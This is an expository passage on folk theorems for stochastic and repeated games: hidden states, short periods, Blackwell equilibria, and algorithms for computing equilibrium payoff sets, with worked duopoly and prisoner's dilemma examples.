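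In a hidden-state game, the players' shared belief about the state serves as the state variable. This belief can take infinitely many values, so theorems for finitely many states don't apply. Yamamoto shows that a folk theorem still holds if every next state and every signal has positive probability, whatever the current state and the players' actions. The players can then never permanently rule out a state, and their initial belief stops mattering in the long run.

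This condition excludes many applications. For example, fishers who take too much this year know that the stock cannot be at its highest level next year. Yamamoto therefore also proves the theorem under weaker conditions on how players can rule states in or out. These conditions cover a fishery in which nobody can count the fish, but not Renault and Ziliotto's game, which has several states that the players can never leave.

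Yamamoto's proof has to replace punishments of a fixed length T, because with infinitely many beliefs the offender's average payoff over T periods may stay well above the long-run minimum even if T is large. Instead, after each period a public lottery continues the punishment with probability q. For the offender, this is equivalent to an infinite game with discount factor qδ, so the other players can use the harshest strategy for that game.

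### Patient players and short periods

A discount factor δ close to 1 can mean that players care about the distant future or that they can react quickly. If players discount the future at a rate r per year and each period lasts Δ years, then δ = e^(−rΔ), which approaches 1 as either r or Δ shrinks to 0. In a repeated game without a changing state, lowering r and shortening Δ have the same effect. Pęski and Wiseman's *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes* (2015) shows that their effects differ when the state changes at a fixed rate per year.

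Suppose that a state lasts 30 years on average and that players discount the future at 5% a year. The current state then accounts for 60% of the discounted future, whether players act once a year or once a day. At a discount rate of 1%, the share is 23%, and it approaches zero as the rate does. The starting state matters less as players become more patient, but not as they act more often. Folk theorems that require independence from the starting state therefore do not cover the case where only the periods get shorter.

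In the market that a firm can capture, this difference determines whether the firms cooperate. Suppose a capture lasts 30 years on average and periods are so short that investing costs almost nothing. At a discount rate of 5%, the firm expects an average payoff of at least 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 from capture, even if it earns nothing after its rival returns. This is more than the 1 it gets by cooperating, so no punishment can deter the firm from investing, however soon the punishment comes. At 1%, the same calculation gives only 0.46, and a severe enough punishment would deter the firm.

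Each race costs only one period's profit, so shorter periods make the threat of races weaker. As the length of a period approaches zero, the threat deters nobody at any discount rate. But with periods of fixed length, the same threat always works if the firms are patient enough. The result for short periods assumes that developing the product takes one period, however short. If it took a year regardless, shorter periods would not make investing or racing cheaper.

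Pęski and Wiseman also prove a folk theorem for short periods, which applies even if some states are permanent. They have to redefine which payoffs count as achievable, because a plan that gives every player more than the minmax payoff at the start may leave someone too little after the state changes, and that player would then abandon it. Punishments are limited in the same way, since players can threaten only what they would be willing to do in the next state. They therefore look for the largest collection of payoffs, with one set for each state, in which every payoff relies only on future payoffs from the same collection. Under suitable conditions on signals, this collection generally matches the equilibrium payoffs when periods are short enough.

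### One plan for every higher discount factor

The folk theorems allow players to use a different plan at each discount factor. For games without a changing state, *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* examines how much players lose if they use a single plan for all sufficiently high discount factors.

They lose nothing if the punishment is permanent play of a one-shot equilibrium, as in grim trigger. Difficulties arise when the harshest punishment requires the punishers to choose at random between actions. To do so willingly, they must expect the same total payoff from each action. Let d₀ be the difference between two actions in this period's payoff, d₁ the difference it causes in the next period, and so on. The punisher is indifferent if

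d₀ + δd₁ + δ²d₂ + … = 0.

Later rewards can make this sum zero at one particular δ. The sum is zero at every δ in a range only if each term is zero, including d₀. Players can therefore randomise only between actions that give them the same payoff in the current period. In one of the paper's examples, this raises the lowest payoff that player 2 can impose on player 1 from 0.5 to 0.75. A folk theorem still holds, with these higher minimum payoffs in place of the usual ones.

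The requirement is stricter when players cannot see one another's actions. With noisy public signals and no public lottery, players in almost every game can randomise only when playing a one-shot equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma where each player receives separate private signals about the other, permanent defection is the only remaining equilibrium.

Many of the plans in the earlier games with changing states also pass this test, because their incentive conditions become easier to meet as δ rises. A cartel can always charge the monopoly price, and neighbours can always share equally, at every δ above their respective thresholds. The efficient fishing plan fails the test because it changes with δ, as more patient fishers should leave more fish in the water. Its threshold therefore applies to a family of plans, one for each δ.

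Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, relaxes the requirement so that it can apply to more stochastic games. A plan need only be an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount by deviating, and it must remain one when players' time preferences change slightly. In every two-player game with finitely many states and actions, a finite list of such plans covers all discount factors up to 1, for any given margin of error. With more than two players, this depends on whether every finite game has payoffs that a single plan can approximately sustain for all sufficiently patient players, which is an open problem. The plans may need to depend on past events even when the current state contains everything relevant to future payoffs, because players have to balance how well a plan does under different time preferences.

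The set of equilibrium payoffs need not grow as the discount factor δ rises, even when every plan remains an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Yamamoto give an example with one player who has nothing to decide and receives 1 and 0 in alternate periods. If the first payoff is 1, the discounted average is 1/(1 + δ), which is 0.67 at δ = 0.5 and 0.53 at δ = 0.9. An average of 0.67 is therefore possible at δ = 0.5 but not at δ = 0.9, although incentives play no role.

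In a repeated game without a changing state, a payoff that players can sustain at one δ remains sustainable at a higher one if they can use a public lottery. They use the lottery to mix the old rewards and punishments with the target payoff. This makes the differences in future payoffs smaller, but they still deter cheating because the players now give them more weight. With a changing state, the same plan is worth different amounts in different states, and these amounts shift with δ, so the mixture no longer produces the target payoff.

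### Computing the whole set

When no formula can be derived, a computer can find all equilibrium payoffs at a given δ. *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with imperfect public monitoring* (Karabegovic, 2024) turns a method from work by Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti into a practical program. The method starts with a set of payoffs that is certainly too large, usually all feasible payoffs at or above the minmax. It then keeps only those that players could achieve by some choice of actions today followed by payoffs from the set tomorrow, with no gain from deviating. It repeats this step on the smaller set until the set stops shrinking. A stochastic game has one set for each state, and tomorrow's payoffs come from the set for tomorrow's state.

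The duopoly with booms and slumps shows how this works. Demand there is independent over time and the punishment payoff is zero, so one number is enough to describe the set, the highest average industry profit V. Given V, the firms can sustain a profit of at most δV/(1 − δ) in any period. The next value of V is therefore

(1 − δ) × E[min(Π, δV/(1 − δ))] + δV,

where Π is 3 in a boom and 1 in a slump. Starting from the monopoly average of 2 at δ = 0.55, V falls to 1.88, 1.77 and 1.69 and eventually settles at 1.29, the value found earlier. At δ = 0.6 it stays at 2 from the start, while below 0.5 it shrinks to zero. The lowest δ at which the monopoly profit survives is 0.6, which is the threshold for the best payoff. Unlike a threshold for a named plan, it takes every possible plan into account.

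With two players and unequal payoffs, each set is an area with many corners, and the number of corners can grow with every step. For repeated games in which players see each other's actions, Kenneth Judd, Şevin Yeltekin and James Conklin solved this in 2003 by approximating the set with simpler shapes, one slightly too large and one slightly too small. Abreu and Yuliy Sannikov later found that most corners can be dropped at each step, and with Benjamin Brooks they extended the approach to two-player stochastic games.

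The two approximations put bounds on a threshold. At a given δ, the best payoff is certainly an equilibrium payoff if it lies inside the smaller shape and not one if it lies outside the larger. In a repeated game with a public lottery, one can then narrow down the threshold by testing values of δ between these two cases. With a changing state, this method can miss values where cooperation fails, so the whole range needs checking. In the market with p = 0.1, for example, testing only δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.99 would show cooperation at both but miss the wide gap between them where it fails.

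Karabegovic's program handles players who see only a noisy public signal. In her prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player loses 1. If players could see each other's actions, grim trigger would sustain cooperation whenever δ ≥ 1/3. Instead they see a good signal with probability 2/3 if both cooperate and 1/2 if one defects. For every δ up to 0.8, the computed set of equilibrium payoffs shrinks to the mutual defection payoff. At δ = 0.9, a larger set remains when the program stops after 44 steps. The computed set always contains the true one, so these results rule out cooperation for δ up to 0.8 but leave open whether players can cooperate at 0.9. The calculation took about ten minutes with simplified shapes, whereas the exact version needed 64 hours for the first 17 steps.
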